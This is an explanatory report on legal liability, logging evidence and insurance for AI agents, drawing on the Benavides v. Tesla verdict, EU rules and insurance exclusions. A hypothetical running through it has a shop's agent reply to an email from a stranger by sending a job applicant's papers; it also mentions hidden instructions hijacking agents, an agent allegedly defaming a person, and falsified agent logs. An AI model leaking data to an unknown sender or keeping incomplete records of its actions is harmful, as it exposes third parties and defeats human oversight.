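The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires companies to report some crashes if the automation was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended (*Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, 2025). The rule covers both self-driving systems and driver assistance that controls steering and speed together. The crash must also have had serious results, such as a death, a trip to hospital, an inflated air bag or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, though less serious crashes can count for self-driving systems.

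The window prevents companies from leaving out crashes in which the system switched off just before impact. The order even counts a rejected attempt to switch on the automation. Companies must report the more serious crashes within five days of learning of them.

NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), a request to renew the scheme for three years, explains that the agency uses the reports to look for possible safety defects. A report does not mean that the company was at fault. The rule can be over-inclusive because an unnecessary report only creates some paperwork. NHTSA estimates the total burden at about 19,000 hours a year across all the companies.

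The same window would work badly as a liability rule. Suppose a driver takes over smoothly, drives well for 20 seconds, then looks at a text message and hits a parked car. It makes sense for the regulator to hear about that crash, but it would be strange to make the manufacturer pay for it.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steered and controlled the car's speed while the driver was supposed to keep watching the road. McGee pressed the accelerator, raising the car's speed from 45 mph, Autopilot's limit on that road, to 62 mph. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

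The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's pre-trial *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records that Autopilot "aborted" about 1.65 seconds before the collision and displayed a visual alert. At 62 mph, a car travels about 46 metres (150 feet) in that time. McGee had been looking for his phone, so he had little chance to respond to the alert. The car had detected the stop sign, the parked SUV and a pedestrian, but it did not sound an alarm or brake.

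In August 2025, a federal jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Reuters (2025) reported total compensatory damages of $129 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

| Part of the award | Amount | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|
| McGee's 67% of the compensation | About $86.4 million | Nobody under this verdict, because McGee was not a defendant |
| Tesla's 33% of the compensation | About $42.6 million | Tesla |
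| Punitive damages | $200 million | Tesla |
| Total against Tesla | About $243 million | Tesla |

McGee had already settled with the victims for an undisclosed sum. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo.

Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. In its request to overturn the verdict (Tesla, 2025), the company said that he had overridden the car's safety features and that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash. Some evidence supported the criticism of McGee. He accepted that watching for stop signs was his job, and one of the victims' experts conceded that his phone might have distracted him even without Autopilot.

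The jury's decision is still easy to defend, because some of Tesla's choices had made it likely that drivers would stop paying attention. The manual told drivers to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let them switch it on elsewhere. When a driver ignored repeated warnings, the car issued a "strikeout" that disabled Autopilot. The driver could restore it by shifting into park and then back into drive, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on his final drive. Tesla's systems recorded the strikeouts, but the company did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

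In law, McGee never handed the driving to the car, so he was already responsible when Autopilot aborted. But if a company can see from its own data that the human supervisor is not supervising, relying on that supervisor becomes unreasonable. The same could apply to an AI agent that asks a shopkeeper for approval. If the software firm can see that he approves every request within a second, it has good reason to suspect that he isn't reading them. It could send fewer requests, or hold the most serious ones until he answers a question about them.

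The victims were bystanders, which also mattered. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the drivers, and a driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing in most states, as Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, Passmore's organisation in the ride-hail debate, and other business groups supported Tesla in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). The groups argue that the victims wanted features that were not standard in 2019, and that some had drawbacks. For example, a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may also brake for nothing and cause a crash behind it. They warn that manufacturers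 will abandon useful safety features if providing one exposes them to liability for omitting others.

That objection is stronger for the braking feature than for the strikeouts. Tesla already had a system for detecting inattentive drivers and could have made the lockout longer without inventing anything new. One expert thought a longer lockout would have prevented the crash, although Tesla called this speculation.

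The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the appeals court to reverse the verdict, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court based that limit on Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive award would fall to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) shows that the appeal was still pending in summer 2026.

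### When agents from different companies work together

Suppose the shop had no bookkeeper, and its purchasing agent instead passed the unpaid bill, with the debtor's name but no address, to a debt-collection agent run by a second company. The collection agent asks a third company's tracing agent for the address, and the tracing agent returns the closest match. The collection agent treats the debtor's identity as confirmed and sends demands to the wrong café. Together the agents have harmed a café that had nothing to do with the debt, although each did roughly what its maker intended.

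Srinivasan argues in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal that the usual chain of responsibility from developer to deployer to user fails here. That chain assumes that a person authorised a particular AI system. The shopkeeper chose the purchasing agent, but software selected the other two agents during the job, and the software firm may not know that the tracing agent was involved.

Several familiar rules then become hard to apply. Product liability rules for products made of several companies' parts assume that somebody selected the parts in advance. A court would have to decide whether the software firm had "assembled" a product from agents it had never heard of. The EU's rule on component makers raises a similar difficulty, because the software firm may not have controlled the tracing agent's integration. Vicarious liability requires a principal who authorised the work, and it is unclear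 who authorised the tracing agent. A court could treat the three companies as joint wrongdoers, but it would need a record of the messages each agent sent to the next, and companies often don't keep one.

Srinivasan also objects that California's AB 316 does not specify which of the companies loses the defence that the AI acted autonomously. This seems too pessimistic, since the statute is broad enough that probably none of them could use that defence. But each company can blame the others, as with a single agent.

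She suggests three ways a legislature could divide the loss. Suppose the café loses $30,000, and a court would assign 50% of the fault to the software firm, 20% to the collection company and 30% to the tracing company, which has no money.

| Rule | What the café can recover |
|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $30,000 from either company that can pay |
| Proportional fault | $21,000: $15,000 from the software firm and $6,000 from the collection company |
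| Presumption against the company behind the coordinating agent | $30,000 from the software firm, unless it rebuts the presumption |

The presumption is well justified because the software firm, unlike the café, can limit which outside agents its own agent may use and refuse to deal with companies that have no insurance. But if the firm could rebut the presumption simply by blaming the tracing company, the café would again be left with a claim against a company that can't pay. It would be better to make the software firm compensate the café first and let it recover what it can from the others. The main drawback is that cautious firms might let their agents work only with those of large, well-funded partners, which would shut out small specialists.

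Liability also shouldn't depend on what a developer calls the transfer. OpenAI's distinction between a handoff and a request for help is technically useful. But if a handoff released the first company from liability, companies would have a reason to design every request as a handoff.

### When should responsibility pass?

A legislature could make responsibility pass at the moment of handoff, after a fixed window, or once the recipient has had a real chance to check. These rules would produce different results in three of the situations above:

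| Situation | At the moment of handoff | After 30 seconds | After a real chance to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A self-driving car returns control 1.65 seconds before an unavoidable crash | Driver | Manufacturer | Manufacturer |
| A driver steers safely for 20 seconds after taking over, then reads a text and crashes | Driver | Manufacturer | Driver |
| A bookkeeper relies on an entry falsely marked "address confirmed" | Bookkeeper | Bookkeeper | Mainly the software firm |

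The simplest rule is to pass responsibility at the moment of handoff, which is often easy to establish, but this would reward a company for designing an agent that hands over control just before things go wrong. Keeping the company responsible for a fixed period after handoff removes that incentive, but no single period suits both a driver taking over a car and a bookkeeper receiving accounts. A fixed period also doesn't account for whether the recipient had the information needed to find the error.

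The third rule produces the most sensible answers. *Mata* fits it, because the lawyers had the time and a reliable way to look up the decisions. The British immunity is also partly based on it, since it protects someone who takes over too late to prevent the harm. Recipients should be responsible if they had the chance to check the work or prevent the harm, even if they didn't use it. Otherwise, a bookkeeper could avoid responsibility by never opening the accounts.

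A real chance to affect the result requires enough time, the relevant information and the power to change it. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes handoffs between the people who build and run AI systems as points where responsibility shifts or where specific evidence must pass between roles. A software firm that withholds the evidence should therefore remain responsible.

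Companies and professionals want to know in advance when their responsibility ends, but this rule leaves them uncertain because people could dispute what counts as "a real chance" in every case. A legislature could reduce this uncertainty by combining the rule with a time limit for each kind of work. For example, it might presume that a bookkeeper had a real chance to check after five working days, unless the problem was hidden in the accounts or the bookkeeper found it sooner. For live control, the limit would have to be based on measurements of people doing that particular job.

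Even then, responsibility can be shared. The *Benavides* jury divided it between a driver who should have been watching and a company that had made it too easy for him to stop watching. A court could also divide responsibility in the café's case, giving the bookkeeper a larger share if the missing address was obvious and the software firm a larger share if its agent had hidden the omission.

The rule needs adjusting when the recipient is another agent. The collection agent could check the bill in a fraction of a second, but it can't pay compensation, so the rule should depend on whether the company that runs it had a chance to check. That company should take on responsibility only if it agreed to accept this kind of job and received enough information to spot the missing address. Until then, the software firm that sent the job should remain responsible.

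## How can anyone prove which phase an agent was in?

A ride-hail app records one status at a time for each driver, and after a crash the company has to share when the driver logged on and off. An agent can have several statuses at once. The shop's purchasing agent might be waiting for a supplier to confirm an order, checking the shelves because a timer went off, and relying on another company's agent to finish part of an earlier job, all at the same time. Log-on times would not show what it was doing, because the agent is always logged on. A court needs a record of the act that caused the harm and of what led to it.

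### What the log has to show

| Entry | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|
| The instruction, or the condition the user had set, and when it took effect | Whether a task had started |
| A link from that instruction to each later step | Whether the harmful step belonged to the task |
| The permissions in force at that moment | Who had made the step possible |
| Any approval, and exactly what the person approved | Whether the user accepted the step |
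| The time, contents and recipient of any handoff, and when the recipient opened it | Whether someone else had taken over and could check |

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) has a similar list, which also includes the data the agent touched and any point where it referred a decision upwards.

Log entries have to be specific. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines a September 2026 draft from the IETF, which writes internet standards. The draft's minimum log includes the action an agent requested but not details such as an email's recipient. Such a log would show that the shop's agent sent an email during the night, but not that it went to a stranger.

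### A disputed night at the shop

In the original example, the shelves were full when the agent leaked the job applicant's papers, so the agent was on standby. Suppose instead that the shop was short of oat milk that night, and the software firm's log looked like this:

| Time | What the agent did | What prompted it | Permission used | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 03:00:00 | Woke up | Timer | None | Not required |
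| 03:00:04 | Found too little oat milk and opened task 88 | Stock level set by the shop | Read stock records | Not required |
| 03:00:31 | Ordered 50 crates from the usual supplier | Task 88 | Supplier account and payment card | Not required |
| 03:01:10 | Read an email from an unknown address, "Problem with your order" | *Blank* | Read inbox | Not required |
| 03:01:42 | Replied, attaching the applicant's papers | *Blank* | Send email to any address | Not required |
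| 03:02:15 | Received the supplier's confirmation and closed task 88 | Task 88 | Read inbox | Not required |
| 03:02:40 | Sent the month's accounts to the bookkeeper | Month-end rule set by the shop | Send email to any address | Not required |

The papers left the shop while task 88 was open. The software firm argues that the leak was part of the task, because the agent had just placed an order and opened an email that seemed to be about it. The shop argues that the agent reads its whole inbox whenever it wakes, and would have opened this email even if the shelves had been full. Both accounts fit the log, because the column that should link the email to task 88 or the timer is blank.

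If the firm is right, a court would start with what the shop had asked for, but if the shop is right, nobody had asked for anything and the court would start with the schedule and permissions the firm had designed. The timing supports the firm's account, but only by accident, since the task would have been closed if the agent had read the email two minutes later. Older logs might be more helpful, because the shop's account would look much stronger if they showed that the agent had read its new email about a minute after waking every night that month.

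Whichever side is right, the log shows that the agent could send files to any address without approval, both on standby and during a task, and that is evidence against whoever chose the setting. The log's last line shows when the agent sent the accounts but not when the bookkeeper opened them, so it can't establish when the bookkeeper first had a chance to check them.

The blank column is hard to fill in. Ordinary software can record that a timer started a session or that a task was open. But here the timer and task 88 share a session, so those records don't show which one led the model to open the email. The model's own explanation afterwards may be plausible but wrong. A firm could avoid much of this problem by running the inbox check and the order as separate sessions, each with its own permissions.

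### Who holds the log?

The software firm runs the agent, so it has the fullest log. The laboratory may have the requests that reached its model, the shop may see only a summary, and the applicant has no records. Yao acknowledges that this creates a conflict of interest, because the company most likely to face a claim also controls the main evidence. The user of a self-hosted agent like MJ Rathbun has the same conflict, and Yao expects the evidence there to be scattered across settings files, scheduled tasks, drafts and the records of outside platforms.

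Companies often respond by offering a tamper-evident log. In one common design, each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so if someone later changes an entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next one. Such a log is worth having, partly because an attacker who takes over an agent may try to erase the evidence. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the US standards agency NIST has called for logs that agents can't tamper with.

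However, a log can be free of tampering and still be incomplete. Zhao gives an invented example in which a firm's signed log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, but its mail gateway, which a different team runs, shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao also cites an experiment in which researchers made 28 omissions and false entries in a log kept by an agent's own software. The fingerprint chain detected none of them, and a log kept outside that software detected all 28.

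Zhao therefore wants a second party to record every kind of consequential action. In the shop's case, the email provider could confirm that the papers were sent at 03:01:42 and show where they went, even if the software firm's log omitted the email. But the provider could not show whether the email was part of task 88. An outside record is good evidence of what an agent did and when, but usually only the firm's own system links the action to an instruction.

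Approvals have a similar weakness, because the agent's software often records them. If the log shows that the shopkeeper clicked "yes" in the agent's chat window, the only evidence of that click comes from the agent's own software. Zhao prefers an approval that names the recipient and the exact file, issued by a separate server before the agent acts. Even that would not show what the shopkeeper understood when giving the approval.

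### If the record is missing

A claimant normally has to prove the case, so a missing log helps the defendant. Yao would reverse this. If the party that controlled the logging kept incomplete or self-serving records, a court could treat that as evidence of a defective design. It could also assume that the missing entry would have hurt that party (an adverse inference), or require the party to disprove the claim. In the shop's dispute, the court could assume that the blank entry would have pointed to the timer, and the software firm would have to show that the entry belonged to task 88.

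Zhao is more cautious about gaps in the records. In another of the invented cases, a company loses an hour of approval records while moving its storage, and Zhao's method labels an email sent in that hour "undecidable". Reporting a breach would be an error, because the email may have been approved. This verdict is compatible with Yao's rule for deciding who should lose when the evidence shows nothing, because it only describes what the evidence shows.

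Yao's rule seems right for a software firm that could have filled in the column with little effort. It is harsher on a small business that installed a free AI agent and never changed the logging settings, and a court would probably consider how easily each party could have kept the record. The rule also doesn't help a victim much if they can't identify the party that controlled the log, as in Scott Shambaugh's case.

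### Logging and disclosure in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. Zhao points out that the Act does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. More detailed standards were nearly finished in September 2026. An international one on AI logging was a final draft, and a European one was awaiting approval.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that agents are not necessarily high-risk, so many of them will also fall outside the logging duty. Once the postponed rules take effect, the shop's agent would probably need logs for ranking job applicants but not for ordering milk.

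The EU's product liability rules cover more agents but fewer kinds of harm. If an agent wipes a stranger's family photographs, the stranger must first present enough evidence to make a claim plausible under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). The court must then order the software firm to disclose the relevant evidence it has, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the firm to present the evidence in an understandable form, which helps when the raw log runs to thousands of lines. If the firm does not comply, the court presumes that the agent was defective unless the firm proves otherwise.

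Under strict liability, the stranger may not need to prove the phase, because a defect counts whether the agent was waiting or working. This is an advantage when the log is unclear.

The duty to disclose covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal". Read literally, this means a firm that never kept a log has nothing to hand over, so it might escape the presumption of a defect that a firm hiding its log would face. Two other rules reduce this problem. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, although a firm could dispute whether a logging duty is such a rule. And the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that whatever is to be presumed is likely. A missing log would probably make that difficulty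 easier to show, but the claimant would still need some evidence of what went wrong.

### Following a job from one agent to the next

A company's log covers only what its own agent did. In the earlier example of three agents pursuing the wrong café, the software firm's log might show only that its agent sent a bill to a debt-collection agent. Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record at every handoff of which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. She also wants each agent to have a verifiable identity, because even a perfect record of what "agent 4417" did is of little use if nobody knows whose agent it was.

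Parts of this already exist. OpenTelemetry, an open project for monitoring software, has published common formats for recording agents' actions and tool calls, and NIST has made agent identity a research priority. Srinivasan argues that the missing piece is a law requiring companies to use such tools. *Auditable Agents* (2026) also finds that existing monitoring tools do not establish who was responsible for an action or protect the record from changes. The logging system it describes only partly captures chains of delegation. Monitoring tools mainly help engineers find faults, so a company could adopt one in good faith and still have a record that is poor evidence in court.

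### Delegation credentials

A delegation credential is a signed permission stating who allowed an agent to act, what it may do and for how long. The IETF draft that Zhao examined, which is still a work in progress, would have a server issue these credentials and keep its own record of them. Such credentials could supply the clear authorisation that Zhang and Xu would require of certified agents.

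Credentials mostly prove authority, but they could also help prove which phase an agent was in. If the shop's agent had received a new permission for each task, valid only until the task closed, the permission used for each act would have shown which task the act belonged to. While on standby, the agent would have had no permission to send files, so the stranger's email would probably have achieved nothing. Instead, the agent had standing permissions, which are convenient because they work at any time. It sent the applicant's papers and the month's accounts under the same one, so the permission doesn't show which task either act belonged to.

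### Signed payment records

Payment companies have gone further than most, because banks and shops already have to settle disputes over who authorised a purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a Google-developed specification for purchases by agents, distinguishes purchases made with the user present from those made without them. If the user is present, they see and approve the final basket and price. Otherwise, they sign limits in advance, and the agent later signs the final purchase with its own key. The seller and the payment companies use ordinary code, not an AI model, to check that the purchase fits the limits, and they issue signed receipts.

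If the shop's agent ordered 500 crates of milk instead of 50, these records could show whether the shopkeeper had approved that order, had signed limits that allowed it, or had done neither. That would matter a great deal in a dispute with the software firm. The order for oat milk at 03:00:31 was part of a task even though the shopkeeper was presumably asleep, because a user's absence does not put an agent on standby. The records cover only purchases, so they would show nothing about the leaked papers. AP2 does not yet cover one agent passing its authority to another, or how long companies must keep the records.

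Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, which still has to review and develop it. Some related products are already on sale, including a virtual card for agents that Mastercard launched in September 2026 (Sataua, 2026, *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*). Cardholders can cap an agent's spending, require approval or let it buy without asking each time. Mastercard has also developed a record called Verifiable Intent, which shows who authorised the agent and what it was allowed to buy.

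Visa was still deploying its main agent payment product in September, but it launched a new version of a wallet for agents in November, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026). EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, is developing a service that would let companies involved in a payment look up what the consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

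None of these records determines who pays. When Sataua asked Mastercard who would be responsible for an incorrect or unauthorised purchase, the company referred back to Verifiable Intent and did not name anyone.

### Cost and privacy

Detailed logs slow agents down only slightly, but they cost money to keep. *Auditable Agents* measured a delay of less than ten milliseconds for a system that checks each action before it happens and records it securely. Storing the records and paying someone to search them could be a burden for a small firm, though cheaper insurance might offset part of the cost. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) used simulated customers to test a way of pricing insurance from the record of each job. It cut the average pricing error from about $17,700 to $569, compared with pricing by product alone.

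Privacy is the more serious objection. A complete log of the shop's agent would contain the applicant's papers, so anyone who broke into the log could leak them a second time. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends encrypting sensitive fields, restricting access by purpose and managing how long companies keep records. A log can also store a file's fingerprint instead of the file, which is enough to prove which file left the shop. *When Agents Act Unwatched* proposes giving each reader a different view of the log. The applicant would see only the action that involved them, the reason given for it, the company responsible and how to seek a remedy.

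These measures deal with most of the privacy problem, but deleting records early can harm victims' claims. The EU's product liability directive gives injured people three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. A firm that deletes its logs after a few months may destroy the evidence before the victim knows whom to sue. A reasonable compromise would be to delete the contents of emails and files early but keep the times, permissions, links and recipients for as long as someone could bring a claim.

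## Will existing insurance pay for what an agent does?

Most business insurance policies predate AI agents, so whether a policy pays for an agent's act often depends on wording written without agents in mind. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard clauses they can use to exclude AI. A much smaller group of insurers sells policies that expressly cover it.

### Four policies and four ways to refuse

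A firm like the one that runs the shop's purchasing agent may have several kinds of liability insurance. General liability covers bodily injury, property damage and what insurers call personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. Professional liability covers mistakes in the work a firm does for others, and technology companies buy a version written for software. Cyber insurance covers data breaches and attacks on computers. Directors' and officers' insurance covers claims against the people who run a company.

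Each insurer would have some argument for refusing a claim:

| Claim | Policy the firm might use | How that insurer might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The job applicant's leaked papers | Cyber | Nobody broke in, because the agent used access the shop had given it |
| The other shop's cancelled order | Professional | The agent hacked a supplier, so this belongs under the cyber policy |
| The café's false debt | General liability, as defamation | The firm's software made a mistake, so this belongs under the professional policy |
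| Shareholders say the managers hid the agent's faults | Directors' and officers' | The claim concerns AI, which the policy excludes |

Some of these arguments would fail, but all are plausible enough to delay payment. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, trace the problem to causation. AI may be the cause of a loss, the tool somebody used, the product that failed or just part of the background, and each description points to a different policy. For example, they say it is unclear whether hidden instructions that take over an agent count as "unauthorized access" under a cyber policy.

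Coverage can also depend on how a policy defines "user". CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think tank paper, describes advice to corporate security chiefs, after the attack on Hugging Face, to check that definition in their cyber and technology policies. If the word means only an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what a rogue agent does.

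### Silent coverage

When a policy neither includes nor excludes AI, insurers call any cover it gives "silent". The term comes from cyber insurance. About 20 years ago, insurers found that ordinary policies were covering hacking losses they had never priced (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). They responded by excluding those losses and selling separate cyber policies.

Silent coverage can be good for the policyholder, since courts often read unclear wording against the insurer that drafted it. The law firm Jones Day (2026) thinks an existing cyber or property policy might cover even income lost when an AI logistics platform fails. But the policyholder may have to sue to find out, and the insurer has collected no premium for the risk.

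*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the vast majority of the risk from agents is now in silent coverage, meaning policies that neither explicitly cover nor exclude it. CSIS reports the estimate as more than 90%. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells explicit cover for agents and so gains if businesses worry about silent coverage. Still, the general point isn't controversial, since insurers give the same reason for their exclusions.

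### The standard exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which also drafted the ride-hail exclusion, published its generative AI forms in July 2025 for use from January 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes all three kinds of harm from a general liability policy if they arise out of generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 is for separate policies that cover products and finished work.

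ISO defines generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", including text and code. The purchasing agent runs on such a model, so it probably counts as generative AI. But an insured business could argue that the harm came from an action rather than from content. ISO may also see some doubt on this point, because CSIS reports that ISO confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting exclusions specifically for agents.

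The words "arising out of" make the exclusion broad. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026), a researcher at an insurance marketplace gives the example of a builder who uses AI for only one estimate on a job. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply.

Unlike the ride-hail exclusion, CG 40 47 has no phases, so it applies the same way whether the agent was on standby, was doing a task or had already handed over its work.

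For many agents, though, CG 40 47 removes less cover than it seems to. General liability insurance doesn't usually pay for purely financial losses, so it probably wouldn't have paid the other shop anyway. The exclusion matters more to the café, because telling a debt collector that it owes money might be defamatory. It also matters more to anyone an agent defames, as MJ Rathbun allegedly did to Scott Shambaugh. A private operator like MJ Rathbun's would turn to home insurance. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026), from a trade association of insurance agents, reports that AI exclusions have started to appear there too.

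### The broader exclusions

W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, went much further in 2025 with an "absolute" AI exclusion for professional, directors' and fiduciary liability policies. The exclusion, which National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reprints in full, removes coverage for claims arising from "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone. Berkley defines AI as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. That definition might cover an ordinary spam filter.

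Because an allegation is enough, Berkley could refuse a claim even if AI turned out to have nothing to do with it. Suppose the applicant sues over an email that the agent seems to have sent, and mail records later show that an employee sent it. Berkley could have refused the claim at the start, leaving the firm to pay for its own defence.

The exclusion also affects handoffs, because it expressly applies to a policyholder's failure to spot content that someone else's AI created. A bookkeeper whose policy had this clause and who passed on the agent's false entry would have been responsible for checking the agent's work, but uninsured for failing to check it. The shop and the café might both wrongly assume that the bookkeeper's insurance covered such errors in the accounts.

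AIG and Great American also asked regulators for AI exclusions, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, which relies on the Financial Times. AIG told regulators in Illinois that claims over generative AI would probably increase. It has since said it has no current plans to use its exclusion, CSIS reports.

### What regulators approved and what insurers use

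The news site The Information reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests, with Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approving the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Insuraviews, a company that analyses insurance filings, found that regulators approved only about 41% of filings in the first months of 2026 but refused fewer than 1%. The two figures may be compatible if they cover different filings and many of those Insuraviews counted were still waiting for a decision.

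Big “I” says the few refusals were for wording that was too broad, did not define generative AI properly, conflicted with new state AI laws, or removed the insurer's duty to defend its customer in court.

It's much harder to find out how many businesses have an exclusion in their policy. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) relies on a count by Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, which found 4,078 state filing records by the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. But these are filings, not policies. An insurer that files one clause in 30 states would presumably create 30 records, and each could apply to thousands of customers or to none. Big "I" calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool" that an insurer may use only for its riskiest customers.

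Joe Lam of Verisk, ISO's parent company, helped write the standard exclusions but did not know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (July 2026). In the same article, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes said no leading court case had yet interpreted them. The co-founder of Testudo, a start-up selling replacement cover, was more confident about adoption and forecast that 95% of insurers would use the exclusions immediately (Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*).

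About 40% of the generative AI exclusions that insurers filed were for umbrella and excess policies. If insurers use these exclusions, a business might still be covered for a small AI claim but not for the part of a large claim above its primary policy's limit.

Competition may slow the spread of exclusions. The chief executive of Marsh, an insurance broker, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Some British insurers are writing AI into their policies while American ones focus on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

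Cyber insurers have also tended to confirm cover. In Davis's *AI exclusions are creeping into insurance*, a broker describes clauses confirming that a policy still pays when an attacker uses AI. Such clauses don't necessarily help a firm whose own agent does the damage. The cyber insurer Coalition announced a wider set of AI clauses in December (Insurance Journal, *Markets/Coverages*, 2026).

### Policies written for AI

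CSIS, Leung and colleagues and Big “I” describe the main dedicated products:

| Seller | What it covers | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | A business's promise to its customers about how well an AI system will perform | Pays when performance falls below an agreed level |
| Armilla | Poor performance, invented facts and breaches of regulations | Up to $25 million per policyholder |
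| AIUC | Agents' invented answers, data leaks and copyright claims | Up to $50 million, linked to an audit |
| Testudo | Financial loss, injury, defamation and data disclosure caused by AI output | For businesses that use other companies' AI |
| AXA XL (addition to a cyber policy) | Corrupted training data, rights infringement and breaches of the EU's AI Act | For companies that develop or deploy their own models |

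None of these products suits everyone in the shop example. Testudo's could suit the shop, but the company said it would not insure firms that customise a model and sell the result, which may rule out the software firm. AIUC's policy fits the software firm better. AXA XL's addition excludes businesses that only use a service such as ChatGPT. Munich Re's product backs promises to customers, so it would not normally pay someone who isn't a customer, such as the café.

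The limits would be high enough for a claim over a leaked job application, but too low for the largest claims an AI lab could face. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks in 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright case.

Several of these policies come from "surplus lines" insurers, which states regulate more lightly and whose customers may have less protection if the insurer fails. Rosanes reported in August that no ordinary state-licensed insurer offered a policy that replaced the cover the standard exclusions remove. By contrast, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance when ISO excluded cyber losses.

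### Fifty-five threats and 26 products

Leung and colleagues tried to map the whole market in May 2026. They listed 55 ways AI can cause a loss and compared each with 26 insurance items: 14 AI products, six older kinds of policy and six exclusions. Three people coded each of the 1,430 pairs from public material, using AI models to help find sources.

In 969 pairs, the item was irrelevant or its seller had taken no public position. Of the other 461, sellers claimed to cover the threat in 243, the wording did not mention it in 127, and the wording excluded it in 91. The authors, who declare no financial interest in the insurers, stress that they counted the coverage insurers advertise, not the claims insurers would pay.

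The finding that just over half of the positions were favourable is easy to overstate, because more than half of the items were AI products, and AIUC and Coalition alone supplied 85 of the 243 claims of cover. The researchers also counted ISO's exclusions as removing cover for only three threats, although they accept that a court might read "arising out of" much more broadly.

Eight insurance products are described as covering the disclosure of sensitive information, which is what happened to the applicant. But no product expressly covers or excludes the dangerous combination behind that leak, in which an agent can see private data, read messages from strangers and send messages out. Leung and colleagues think a business should remove one of these three abilities before relying on insurance.

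Insurers also don't seem to focus on the most common harms. A companion study compared the same threats with 3,054 reported incidents. Seven products covered a model's gradual loss of accuracy, for which the study found no incidents, but only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent problem. Public reports probably miss gradual failures, so this comparison may overstate the mismatch.

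### Completed operations

Insurers already distinguish between work in progress and work handed over. If a plumber floods a flat while fitting a boiler, the plumber's general liability insurer treats the damage as arising from current operations. If the boiler leaks three months later, the claim falls under "completed operations" cover. Work typically counts as complete once the plumber has done everything in the contract or the customer has started using the work, even if it later needs repairs.

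The agent's monthly accounts look like finished work in this sense because the bookkeeper receives them at a clear moment, but the agent itself does not, because the software firm keeps running and updating it. More importantly, this insurance covers bodily injury and property damage, so it would not pay for the café's lost business.

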